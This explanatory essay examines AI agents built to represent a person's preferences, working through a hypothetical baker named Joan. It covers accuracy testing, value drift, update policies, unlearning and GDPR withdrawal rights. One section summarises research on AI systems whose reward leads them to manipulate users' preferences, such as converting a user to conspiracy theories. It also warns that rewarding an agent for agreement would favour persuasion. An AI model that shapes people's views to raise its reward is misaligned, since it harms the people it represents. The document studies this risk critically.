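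The simple models had an advantage, because every dilemma involved the same few facts and they only had to estimate how much weight the person gave to each. They could not have handled a question about a flour contract. But the 20 examples did contain information about each person that the language models failed to use. A vendor that claims its agent has learned Joan's values should be able to show that the agent does at least as well as a simple formula on questions where a formula would work.

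The language models were also too decisive. People often chose to flip a coin, but the models rarely did. When the researchers trained models on choices from 132 people, the models began to flip coins too, but mostly when the person had not. They missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person was undecided. If Joan can't decide between two treatments, an agent that confidently picks one misrepresents her, even if she would have been content with either.

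### Passing for someone in conversation

Joan's sister might judge the agent by chatting with it, but she would mostly learn whether it sounds like Joan. In a game designed by Wellyanto and colleagues, a judge chats with two hidden players, one a person the judge knows and the other an impersonator. The three spend ten minutes discussing an unlikely problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The judge then says which player is the person they know.

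Thirty students played a game in groups of three who knew each other well, in which a judge had to tell one friend from another who was impersonating them. The judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, a result chance could explain. Those who guessed wrong still put the probability that they were right at 72 percent on average.

The researchers built an agent from ten years of the lead author's messages, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Judges who were his friends and colleagues took the agent for him in 7 of 10 rounds against one of his friends, and in 7 of 20 rounds against him. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now well out of date, so a current system would probably be harder to spot.

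For consent, the cues the judges used matter more. In the rounds between people, players mostly relied on vocabulary, typing habits and signs of personality, and rarely mentioned values or preferences. This isn't a flaw in the game, which Wellyanto and colleagues designed to test identity in conversation. But an agent could win by copying Joan's spelling mistakes and her jokes about ovens, and still be wrong about whether she would accept surgery.

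### Why people overrate their own agents

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that Joan is the best judge of her agent, even if she helped to build it. Fell had 12 people in Britain help design agents to represent them on household energy. Each participant filled in a survey, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of them. The participants then corrected their descriptions in hour-long interviews and tried their agents on a few test questions. Afterward, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

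Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new scenarios, agreement between participants and their agents ranged from complete to almost none. The agents did best on questions where the participants mostly agreed and knowing the individual mattered least. The participants sometimes chose the neutral option, but the agents never did, and the agents were more likely to express strong views. Whenever an agent and its principal took opposite sides on a plan to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, the agent favored the plan and the principal opposed it.

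The participants had little chance of noticing any of this. When an agent clearly got a test question wrong in the interview, its description was updated and the question was run again, so most people had just watched their agent succeed when the session ended. They never saw the results from the new scenarios. They also never saw one another's agents, so they could not know how similar the agents' answers were.

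Fell thinks that psychology also played a part. People tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as uniquely true of themselves, as they do with horoscopes, and they like things they helped to make. He calls the combination an "overtrust engine". With 12 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that helping to design an agent caused the excess trust, since people might also overrate an agent that someone else built for them. But the explanation is plausible, and people who overtrusted an agent for these reasons would find it difficult to notice.

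Some participants came to agree with their agents by changing their own minds. One man who had opposed automated control of his appliances read his agent's answer and realized that he objected only to other people controlling them. He may have learned something true about himself. Fell cautions that few people have settled views on energy tariffs, so the later survey is an imperfect record of what they wanted. Even so, if a person adopts the agent's answer, the two will agree even if the agent did not predict the person's view.

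The same difficulty affects an early medical prototype. NUS Medicine's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports 86.7 percent agreement between participants and the system, which a group in Singapore is developing. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Choo, one of the prototype's creators, warned against treating the figure as a measure of success, because high agreement can also come from people going along with an agreeable machine. In about 12 percent of cases, the agent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant was persuaded by its reasoning. If the 86.7 percent includes those cases, the agent matched people's first choices only about 75 percent of the time.

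An agent that changes Joan's mind while she is well may be helping her, provided she knows it is happening. This becomes a problem if she then takes their agreement as proof that the agent understands her, and authorizes it to speak for her when she can't contradict it.

### A test before Joan signs

In a useful test, Joan would answer new questions before seeing the agent's answers, and the company could not adjust the agent afterward and report the improved score. The questions should concern the use she is about to authorize. A good result on medical questions would be no reason to let the agent sign leases. Park and colleagues' agents, for example, did well on attitudes but badly on games with money. Joan should also answer the questions again two weeks later, and her sister should try to predict her answers.

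Suppose the test has 40 questions about accepting or refusing treatment, and the results are as follows.

| Who or what answers | All 40 questions | The 30 on which Joan agrees with most people | The 10 on which she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Joan's agent | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| Joan's sister | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Joan, two weeks later | 36 | 28 | 8 |

The company could truthfully advertise that the agent is 80 percent accurate, that it is more accurate than a close relative, and that its normalized accuracy is 89 percent. Joan would learn more from the last column, which shows that the agent is usually wrong where she differs from most people, and that her sister does somewhat better there.

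The agent can still be useful when it gives the less common answer, which it did four times, three of them correctly. When it gave the common answer, it was right 29 times out of 36, only a little better than Joan's doctors could do without it. She might therefore tell them to take the agent seriously when it gives the less common answer, and to ask her sister in any case.

Joan shouldn't read too much into such small numbers. A score of 32 correct answers out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent, and the ten unusual questions give only a rough indication. More questions would help, if she is willing to answer them. The company could also add results from other people like her, as long as it made clear that they were not about her own agent.

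The test should let both Joan and the agent answer "I don't know", and it should repeat some questions with the options in a different order. When Dickerson and colleagues swapped the order of the two kidney patients, one model changed its choice in more than a third of the scenarios, while another never did. If the order of the options would change whether the agent keeps Joan on a ventilator, she should know that before she signs.

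Joan takes the test while she is healthy and imagining a stroke, but her doctors will consult the agent after she has had one. Even a good test can't completely close that gap. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people close to losing capacity, by comparing an agent's predictions with what these people say they want shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterward. They concede that a patient who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before. The test also goes out of date if the company changes the underlying model, and would have to be repeated.

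Only Joan can give the agent authority, however high it scores. The score would show her how much she risks by granting that authority, and it would help her doctors decide whether to trust the agent's prediction more or less than her sister's. She could also make the test a condition of her permission, so that her doctors may consult the agent only if its current version has done better than the most common answer on questions it had not seen.

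## How values change, and what an agent built from past values should do

Joan's agent may pass its test when she is 52 but misrepresent her at 60, because her views can change while its data stays the same. How much this matters depends on how often and why people change their minds about the decisions they would leave to an agent.

### How often patients change their minds

Most of the evidence concerns preferences about treatment near the end of life, and as of 2014 it suggested that these were fairly stable. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 articles with enough data to calculate how often preferences had stayed the same. In 17 of them, more than 70 percent of preferences were stable. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, and seriously ill patients' preferences were more stable than those of older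 adults without serious illnesses.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a review of 25 later studies with 5,711 patients, is less reassuring. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their minds about a treatment, about where they wanted to die, or about a broader goal such as living longer.

Some of the difference may come from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues classed a patient as unstable after a single change, so each extra interview gave a patient another chance to count as unstable. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each additional interview, but did not measurably differ with longer follow-up. Suppose Joan's settled view never changes, but on any given day she has a 5 percent chance of answering against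 it. Researchers would have about a 10 percent chance of recording a change if they asked her twice, and a 30 percent chance if they asked her seven times. Steady drift would show up mainly in the longer studies. The results fit fluctuation better than drift, though fifteen studies of different diseases can't settle the matter.

A patient's preferences can still really fluctuate. Murali and colleagues link such changes to patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis. In one study they cite, researchers asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours, and the answers varied with the patients' health and emotions. If Joan's answers varied in the same way, an agent that reported a single preference would be misleading even if it was right on average.

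Written instructions seem to change more slowly. In *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021) studied 5,646 older adults who had reported whether their living wills asked doctors to limit treatment. Over eight years, 700 (12 percent) changed that preference. The figure may understate how often people changed their minds, since many never rewrite the document.

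Stability also depends on which value people are asked about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports on frail older people over 24 weeks. At least 80 percent gave steady ratings to the importance of comfort, independence and three other aims, but only 61 percent did for extending life. When deciding on a ventilator, Joan's doctors would most need to know how important extending life is to her.

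### Different answers on different days

People also change their answers within days, when hardly anything in their lives has changed. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same six pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included in the analysis, and all but five of them changed an answer at least once. People repeated their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88 percent of the time on three controversial pairs.

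Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability. When the survey asked people to confirm each choice, they went back and changed it less than 2 percent of the time. They also spent longer, on average, on answers that departed from their usual choice. Their answers were least stable when the two patients were nearly equal by their own standards, as far as the researchers could infer those standards from their other answers. Someone who is indifferent between two patients may pick either one without being inconsistent.

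The team also fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 percent for models of different people. People therefore seemed only slightly more similar to their earlier selves than to other people. Part of the disagreement between sessions comes from the method, since even models fitted to answers from a fixed, perfectly consistent rule agreed only 89 percent of the time.

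Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. Models trained on a person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the people with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable. In three of four tests, the models for the least stable group also got worse as people answered more questions after training. This happened within about two weeks.

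Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. An agent should ignore this change if they were tired, but follow it if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

### Getting used to what one dreaded

Healthy people tend to rate life with an illness lower than patients do. *Decision-making strategies* reports that dialysis patients rated their lives at 0.56 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), while people not on dialysis guessed 0.39. For colostomies, the figures were 0.92 and 0.80. The gap shrinks when researchers ask healthy people to think about how they might adapt.

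One striking case is locked-in syndrome, which leaves people fully aware but able to move little more than their eyes. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey in which 35.8 percent of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they had the condition, and 38.9 percent were unsure. Yet *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 locked-in patients in which 72 percent said they were happy and 7 percent wished for euthanasia. The groups are not quite comparable, because patients who refused treatment and died could not answer the second survey. But the difference is large enough that Joan should hesitate before telling an agent that she could never bear such a life.

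*Adaptation and illness severity* describes adaptation as a change in the person while the new circumstance stays the same. The person may learn to handle a machine, find other pleasures, or deny the problem. A patient on home ventilation, quoted in *Experiences and support needs of patients receiving home mechanical ventilation*, said that five years earlier the idea would have seemed unbearable, but "I can live with that and I can enjoy life with that."

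Adaptation can also change a limit a person set in advance. *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* describes a 44-year-old man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the body. He lived on a ventilator, communicated through a device that tracked his eyes, and wanted to see his young daughter grow up. He had said he would reconsider life-sustaining treatment if the device stopped working for him. As his eye control weakened, he proposed a six-month trial of life in a nearly locked-in state, after which doctors should stop treatment. When he caught pneumonia 29 months after his diagnosis, he could move his eyes only from side to side. He used that movement to ask for intensive care. An agent built from his early statements might well have predicted that he would refuse it.

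### Four explanations for one changed answer

Suppose Joan said at 52 that she would refuse long-term ventilation, and says at 60 that she would accept it. The new answer may be noise, in which case she will probably return to the old one if asked again next week. It may correct an error. Perhaps she thought at 52 that everyone on a ventilator had to live in a hospital, and a nurse has since told her that many live at home. She may have adapted, perhaps because her lungs have weakened and she already sleeps with a breathing machine, which she finds less frightening than she expected. Or her values may really have changed, and she no longer minds depending on other people.

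The right explanation determines which parts of the agent should change, if any. Noise requires no update. Correcting an error should change only the answers that rested on the mistaken belief, so Joan may still refuse a nursing home. If she has adapted, the agent should revise its estimate of what she can tolerate. If she no longer minds dependence, dozens of its answers may be wrong, including some about money and where to live.

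Adaptation and changes of value overlap. Researchers use the term "response shift" for both, and also for changes in how patients use a rating scale. Gligorov and Vitrano imagine a lover of fine food who develops diabetes and comes to value health over eating. That may be a new value, or an old wish to stay alive applied to new facts. *A Matter of Taste?*, which concerns people living with ALS and a feeding tube, says that patients asked about their quality of life tend to report the good things they still experience and treat their disabilities as facts of life. A high rating therefore doesn't show that a patient's values have changed. Joan's agent needs to know her reasons, and the only reliable way to learn them is to ask her while she can still answer.

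### What five years of drift could do

Suppose the agent matches 85 percent of Joan's yes-or-no answers when she signs, and each of her answers has a 5 percent chance of flipping every year. Both rates are invented. A flipped answer can flip back, so if a share u of her answers match her original ones this year, next year's share is 0.95u + 0.05(1 − u) = 0.05 + 0.9u. Since u starts at 1, the share after t years is

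(1 + 0.9^t)/2

which is about 0.795 after five years. The agent is still right where it was right at first and Joan's answer is unchanged, and it has become right where it was wrong and she has since switched to its answer. That gives 0.85 × 0.795 + 0.15 × 0.205, or about 71 percent.

The real rate may be lower for some medical choices. If Lou and colleagues had followed everyone for the full eight years, their figures would imply a flip rate of just under 2 percent a year. At that rate, the agent would still match about 79 percent of Joan's answers after five years.

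Joan could detect drift by taking the same test every year, but she would have to allow for noise. Suppose each answer has a 5 percent chance of differing from her settled view on the day she takes the test. If she took it twice, a week apart, about 10 percent of her answers would differ between the two tests even if she had not changed her mind about anything.

| Time since the first test | Agent's agreement with Joan | Joan's answers that differ from her first ones | The same, if there were only noise |
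|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 85% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 82% | 14% | 10% |
| 2 years | 78% | 17% | 10% |
| 5 years | 71% | 26% | 10% |
| 10 years | 62% | 36% | 10% |

Joan should therefore take each yearly test twice, a week apart. The difference between her two sets of answers is an estimate of noise, and any extra difference from her original answers is a sign of drift. With 40 questions, one year's drift would be too small to distinguish from chance, but five years' drift would probably be visible.

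The formula assumes that each answer changes independently of the others, which is rarely true of values. If Joan stops minding dependence, many of her answers may change together within a month. An agent could score well for seven years and then become wrong about nearly everything her doctors would ask it, so she should also repeat the test after a serious illness or a bereavement.

### Deciding for someone she has not yet become

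Testing can show Joan that she has changed, but when she signs, she has to decide how to handle changes that haven't happened yet. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some of these decisions in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and choosing the one that seems best. An experience may teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way, and it may change what she cares about. Having a child can do both. Beforehand, a person doesn't know what being a parent will be like for her, and she will judge it by preferences she doesn't yet have.

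Becoming locked-in is plausibly another such experience. Joan can read that most of the patients surveyed were happy, but she can't tell whether she would be one of them, or whether she should now trust the judgment of the person she would become. The agent can't tell her either. It may have learned from other patients' accounts how people typically adapt, but Joan's messages don't show what she would be like afterward.

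This doesn't make Joan's consent invalid, or nobody could validly consent to becoming a parent. But it does limit what "informed" can mean. The company can tell her that people often misjudge how they will cope, and that the agent will base its answer on the values she held before the experience. She might still have good reasons to refuse treatment that don't depend on what the experience is like, such as not wanting her sister to spend ten years nursing her.

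Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposed a rule for such choices in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and recommends the option with the highest weighted average of their values. For example, Joan wanted the lease on a third bakery at 52, but by 60 she is less keen on it. Suppose her past, present and future selves each score the two options out of ten, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

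| Option | Joan at 52 | Joan at 60 | Joan at 68 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the lease | 9 | 4 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Turn it down | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.8 |

The rule narrowly favors turning the lease down. If Joan at 52 had a weight of 0.3 and Joan at 60 a weight of 0.4, signing would score higher, 6.1 to 5.4. The scores for Joan at 68 also depend on the choice, because running a third shop for eight years would shape her tastes differently than eight years of free afternoons would.

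The rule usefully makes the disagreement explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights. If Joan chooses them at age 60, her present self largely decides, and if she chose them at 52, her past self does. The scores also need a common scale, or a younger Joan who felt everything intensely would dominate. If the choice is whether to refuse a ventilator, refusing leaves no future Joan whose values could count. An agent built from old messages can fill in only the first column with much confidence. It should ask Joan for the second and admit that the third is a guess.

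### When the agent can change the person

An agent that counts Joan's future preferences can raise its score by doing what she will want or by getting her to want what it does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. At each step t, the person has a cognitive state θ_t that includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines the reward R she gives an action, and the action can change her next state. The designer must decide which state's reward function to use when adding up rewards.

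In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, which is worth 0. Bob dislikes the idea and scores the first showing at −100. That showing turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further showing at +100. Suppose the system could show him the material three times.

| Whose preferences count | Total for three showings | What the system should do |
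|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Convert him |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Convert him |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks resemble the second row, and that chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers resemble the third. The training rewards manipulation even if nobody intends it.

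Serving Bob's initial preferences has its own faults, though it looks safer. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. Asking him again every year may not help, because he will say he wants more of the same. Serving initial preferences can also change a person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. The system pushes him into a poet's life, he comes to hate it, and the system keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

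Making a system optimize only for the near term prevents slow manipulation but not quick tricks such as clickbait. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too restrictive to be useful. The most restrictive allows an action only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would prefer the result to doing nothing, and often no action qualifies. The mathematics also can't distinguish bad influence from good, because the same numbers could describe a man who dreads exercise until a coach gets him to try it, a change most people would welcome.

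A distilled agent that only predicts Joan has no incentive to influence her. Training it further on how often she accepts its answers would create that incentive, because persuading her raises the acceptance rate as effectively as understanding her does. The company should therefore not reward the agent for her agreement.

According to Keswani and colleagues, alignment researchers have developed methods that give recent choices more weight, methods that are robust to noisy answers, and methods that model a person who is still learning what she likes. Each suits a different cause of change, and the data usually doesn't show which cause applies. Giving recent choices more weight would help if Joan's values had changed, but would make the agent worse if she had merely had a bad week.

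### Choosing an update policy

The company could freeze the agent on the day Joan signs. She would then know more exactly what she is authorizing than under any other policy, because her doctors would consult the same version she tested. The drawback is that the agent would go out of date, as the drift calculation shows. But its answers also wouldn't change under pressure. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness* notes that relatives often continue treatment while saying that the patient would not have wanted to live in that condition. Whether the agent's answer should stay the same in such a case depends on how much authority Joan's earlier self has.

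If the agent instead learns continuously from Joan's messages, she has consented to a process whose results she hasn't seen. Its predictions stay closer to her present views, but they may also reflect her moods. Murali and colleagues report a study in which patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift their goals from living longer to quality of life. If Joan had a stroke after a month of despair, her doctors might consult an agent that had just learned to predict that she would refuse treatment. Joan could reduce this problem by having the agent wait several months before learning from a message, but it would then miss her latest real changes of mind.

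A third policy is to change the agent only when Joan approves. The company would show her the old answer, the proposed new one and the messages that prompted the change, and she would choose the answer she endorses. Each update would then have her authority, provided she reads it. She may still approve a change that the agent's own arguments produced, so the company should present the two answers neutrally. When she loses the capacity to consent, the policy stops working and the agent stays at its last approved version, which may be years old if she ignored the notices.

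The most ambitious policy would have the agent predict what Joan would want if she knew more and had thought longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea for humanity as a whole in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". By agreeing to this, Joan would authorize judgments she has never made, and the designers would decide what counts as knowing more or thinking well. A year of reflection among nurses might lead her to a different view from a year among philosophers. Nobody could check the result against anything she had said. A narrow version is easier to justify. If Joan refused a ventilator only because she thought it meant living in a hospital, the agent could point out the mistake, and she or her surrogate could decide what to do.

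Updating only with Joan's approval seems the best default for an agent that might advise her doctors. She could allow continuous learning for flour orders, where her tastes change often and mistakes do little harm. For medical questions, the company should ask her twice, at least a week apart, before treating a new answer as a change of mind. It should also keep her old answers, with their dates and her reasons. If she later loses capacity, her doctors could see that she had refused long-term ventilation at 52, accepted it at 60, and explained why.

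Even then, the doctors should ask Joan whatever she can still answer. Earp and colleagues recommend finding out whatever current attitudes an incapacitated patient can express, because these are clues to earlier preferences and may matter in their own right. The man with ALS could only move his eyes from side to side, but he was able to tell his doctors that way that he wanted intensive care.

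## What withdrawal can undo

Suppose that at 60, Joan uses the company's app to revoke every permission she has given. Within a minute the agent stops answering her doctors and ordering flour. But the company still has nine years of her messages and everything it made from them, and a market-research firm has a spreadsheet of 300 answers that the agent gave on her behalf. Revocation only limits what the agent may do next. This material has to be removed separately, and some of it can't be.

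### What is left when the agent stops

What the company has to delete depends on how it built the agent.

| What remains | What deletion involves | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, interviews and order books | Erasing the originals, working copies and backups | An auditor searches the company's systems |
| A written profile | Deleting a text file | An auditor reads the prompts the software sends |
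| A searchable store | Deleting the records and everything derived from them | An auditor searches it for passages Joan remembers |
| Extra weights trained for Joan | Deleting one small file | An auditor looks for the file and for merged copies |
| Weights shared with other people | Retraining without her data, or an approximation | An auditor compares the model with one that never had her data |
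| Copies held by others | Asking each holder to delete theirs | Hard, unless the company logged every transfer |
| Acts already done | Correcting or renegotiating them one at a time | Joan reads the agent's log |

Files are easy to delete if the company can find them all. Clearing a store of messages takes more care because it may also contain a model's notes on them. Deleting the messages might leave a note that Joan hates depending on other people, so the company should record which messages each note came from. Engineers sometimes merge a person's extra weights permanently into the main model so that it runs faster. Deleting the separate file of weights then leaves the merged copy untouched.

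The company could deal with backups by encrypting each customer's data with a separate key. Destroying Joan's key would make every encrypted backup of her data unreadable, including any the company had lost track of.

An auditor can confirm that a particular file is gone, but nobody can prove that no copy exists. To help detect a retained copy, Joan could mention in her interviews an invented cousin who breeds llamas in Norway. If this cousin appears in a later product's output, somebody probably kept her data, but the cousin's absence would be only weak evidence that the data was deleted.

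The survey firm can delete Joan's row from its spreadsheet, but it can't take her out of averages it has already published. Her doctors should keep the note that her agent predicted she would refuse a ventilator, because it may explain what they did. They should add the date on which she revoked their permission to consult the agent. Any contract the agent signed with her authority still binds her. She will need the agent's log to dispute one, so she should download it before asking the company to delete everything.

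### Taking one person out of a shared model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The exact method is to discard the old weights and train new ones on all the data except the part to be forgotten. If the company removes Joan's messages this way, the new weights contain nothing from them, though other people's messages may still quote her.

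Retraining is cheap for weights that belong to Joan alone. If she wanted to withdraw only her messages from the year her mother was dying, the company could train a new correction on the other eight years. Retraining a large shared model can cost millions, and it would have to be repeated if another contributor withdrew the next day.

Builders can reduce the retraining needed after a withdrawal by planning for it. They might divide 10,000 contributors into 100 groups, train a separate set of extra weights on each group, and combine the answers. If a contributor withdrew, they would retrain only the weights for that person's group, about 1 percent of the work of retraining every set. But each set learns from fewer people, so the combined answers may be worse.

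Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights. Many methods look for weights that maximize

E(F) − λC(R)

where E(F) is the model's average error on the data to forget, C(R) measures how much its behavior has changed on a sample of the data to keep, and λ sets how much that change counts. The model gets worse at reproducing Joan's messages and stays roughly as good at everything else. But a model that has learned to get her messages wrong may still contain them.

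Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether personal information can be recovered from a language model after unlearning. They trained a model to memorize the year of birth, blood type, social insurance number and postcode of 400 invented people, applied five unlearning methods to some of these details, and then tried to recover them with full access to the model. After one common method, the model typically gave nonsense when asked directly for the postcodes, yet the researchers recovered up to 97 percent of them. They argue that auditors need access to a model's internals because questioning it from outside is far from enough.

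Outsiders can often get information back too. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on facts about 200 invented authors, then tried four methods of making it forget two of them. The methods performed strongly on standard tests. But when a second model repeatedly reworded its questions to extract the facts, 72.8 to 84.3 percent of its attempts succeeded, compared with 87.5 percent when none of the methods had been used. These figures are rough because the automated scoring counted partial leaks and agreed with a human check on only seven answers out of ten.

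Simply translating the questions into other languages produced leaks only 2.95 percent of the time, although earlier studies cited in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) recovered information that way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that knowledge that seemed gone after single questions often came back in longer conversations. Stronger unlearning resisted this better, but mainly by making the model's behavior more rigid. Light further training can also bring back some of what a model had apparently forgotten, according to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A company that regularly updates its model might therefore restore Joan's data by accident, so it should repeat any test after each update.

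Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and only filter what goes into the model or comes out of it. Hu and colleagues point out that these methods remove nothing, because the original model is still there behind the filter. If the company only instructs its model not to discuss Joan, it shouldn't tell her that it has deleted her data.

Both experiments may overstate the danger to Joan in one respect, because the researchers deliberately trained their models on the facts in question, while her postcode might appear once among millions of messages. But a postcode is easy to look for, whereas an auditor can't search the weights for her dislike of depending on other people, which is spread across hundreds of messages. *REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) warns that tests on individual items can miss influence that remains in similar examples.

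A better test for values would compare the model after unlearning with one trained without Joan's data. Each would predict her answers to a few hundred questions from her age, sex and occupation. If the unlearned model did clearly better, it would still hold something learned from her data. But this test requires retraining the model without her, which is the expense the company was trying to avoid. The company could instead retrain once without several hundred randomly chosen contributors and use that model to judge the unlearning method in general. A company that promises its customers they can withdraw could more simply keep their data out of shared weights.

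### What European law requires

If Joan lives in the European Union, Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets her withdraw her consent at any time. Before she consents, the company must tell her she can withdraw. Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was, so if she signed up with two taps, the company can't make her write a letter to leave. But if her consent was valid, withdrawing it doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, including the company's training on her messages last year.

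Under Article 17, once Joan withdraws consent, the company must erase her data without undue delay unless it has another legal ground for using it. It may also keep what it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so it could probably keep her invoices and a record of the flour contracts. Article 19 requires it to tell everyone who received the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The regulation doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so Joan couldn't use these rights against a nephew who downloaded a copy of the agent for his own amusement.

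Article 17 applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed that question in December 2024 in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion gives the example of a model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic their voice. Such a model can't count as anonymous, because its purpose is to provide information about that person. Extra weights trained to imitate Joan's answers seem to belong in the same category, in which case she could have them erased along with her messages.

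Shared weights need a case-by-case assessment. The EDPB notes that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model is anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, either by extracting the data directly or by asking the model questions, is insignificant. Regulators must consider any means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Unlearning that hides Joan's data from customers but not from the company's own engineers may well fail this test. If the model passes, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if training on her messages slightly improved its predictions about bakers.

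If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, though they must consider whether that is proportionate and whether retraining would be enough. Joan is in a weaker position because she agreed to the training and later changed her mind. She can request erasure, but the EDPB's discussion of remedies concerns unlawful training and leaves open whether a company must retrain an expensive shared model when one willing contributor withdraws.

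### A British bill on digital twins

Britain has its own version of the GDPR, but Chi Onwurah MP (2026), who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, wants a law specifically about digital twins. Her main targets are social media platforms and chatbots that model their users from likes, purchases and viewing habits, a practice she calls "stealth-twinning".

Her briefing paper, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, proposes banning anyone from creating a digital twin of a person without explicit consent, the standard British law already uses for sensitive data. Children under 13 could not consent. Exemptions would include educational research and people who have died. The provisional definition covers a digital replica that simulates a person's appearance or "cognitive performance" and has characteristics such as personality, values or preferences.

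Joan's agent clearly fits that definition. A shop's software that predicts she will buy another rolling pin may not, because it doesn't simulate her. But the definition promised in Onwurah's announcement would cover any model that includes people's preferences, including nearly every recommendation system.

The briefing discusses permission to create a twin but does not mention destroying one. Its idea of consent comes from the UK GDPR, so people would presumably also have the right to withdraw that consent. Onwurah's committee had earlier called for a right to reset algorithms, which is closer to what Joan needs at 60, but the government has not introduced one.

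Onwurah presented the bill on September 9, 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a bill but seldom produces a law. As of September 10, the UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) page listed the second reading, the first full debate, for November 13. Howse (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass without the government's support in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*.

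### When an employer keeps the agent

Joan at least chose to have an agent. In spring 2026, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released colleague.skill, a free program that turns a departed coworker's messages and documents into a "skill", a package of instructions that an AI agent can follow. According to Jiang's *Colleague Skill*, he built it on a whim in under four hours. His half-joking description promised to "turn cold goodbyes into warm skills" and offered "cyber-immortality". The program went viral among young Chinese workers already anxious about their jobs, and The World of Chinese (2026) reports a joke that distilling some colleagues would only make the AI worse.

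Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) describes a gaming and media company in Shandong province that trained an agent on a former employee's chat logs, work documents and decision-making habits so that it could do his job. Caixin's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) reports on Li Yao, a video editor who resigned and then heard her cloned voice in her former employer's advertisements. She spends her evenings scrolling through videos to find and report the ads, but new ones quickly replace those that are taken down.

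These agents imitate a worker's judgment but act for the employer, so the worker never gave them any authority and, unlike Joan, has none to revoke. At most, the worker can object to the use of their data, voice or name.

Employers have a legitimate claim to some of what such an agent contains. Suppose Tomas, Joan's head baker, leaves after twelve years. Joan paid him while he learned which mill's flour runs damp in March and how to run the old oven on cold mornings, and she could fairly complain if he took his notes with him. A worker at a large Beijing internet company told China Daily that valuable employees take their experience with them, leaving a gap while new hires learn the job. The Shanghai lawyer You Yunting told Caixin that companies may claim work products, but may not train AI on personal chat logs, emails or behavioral data without consent.

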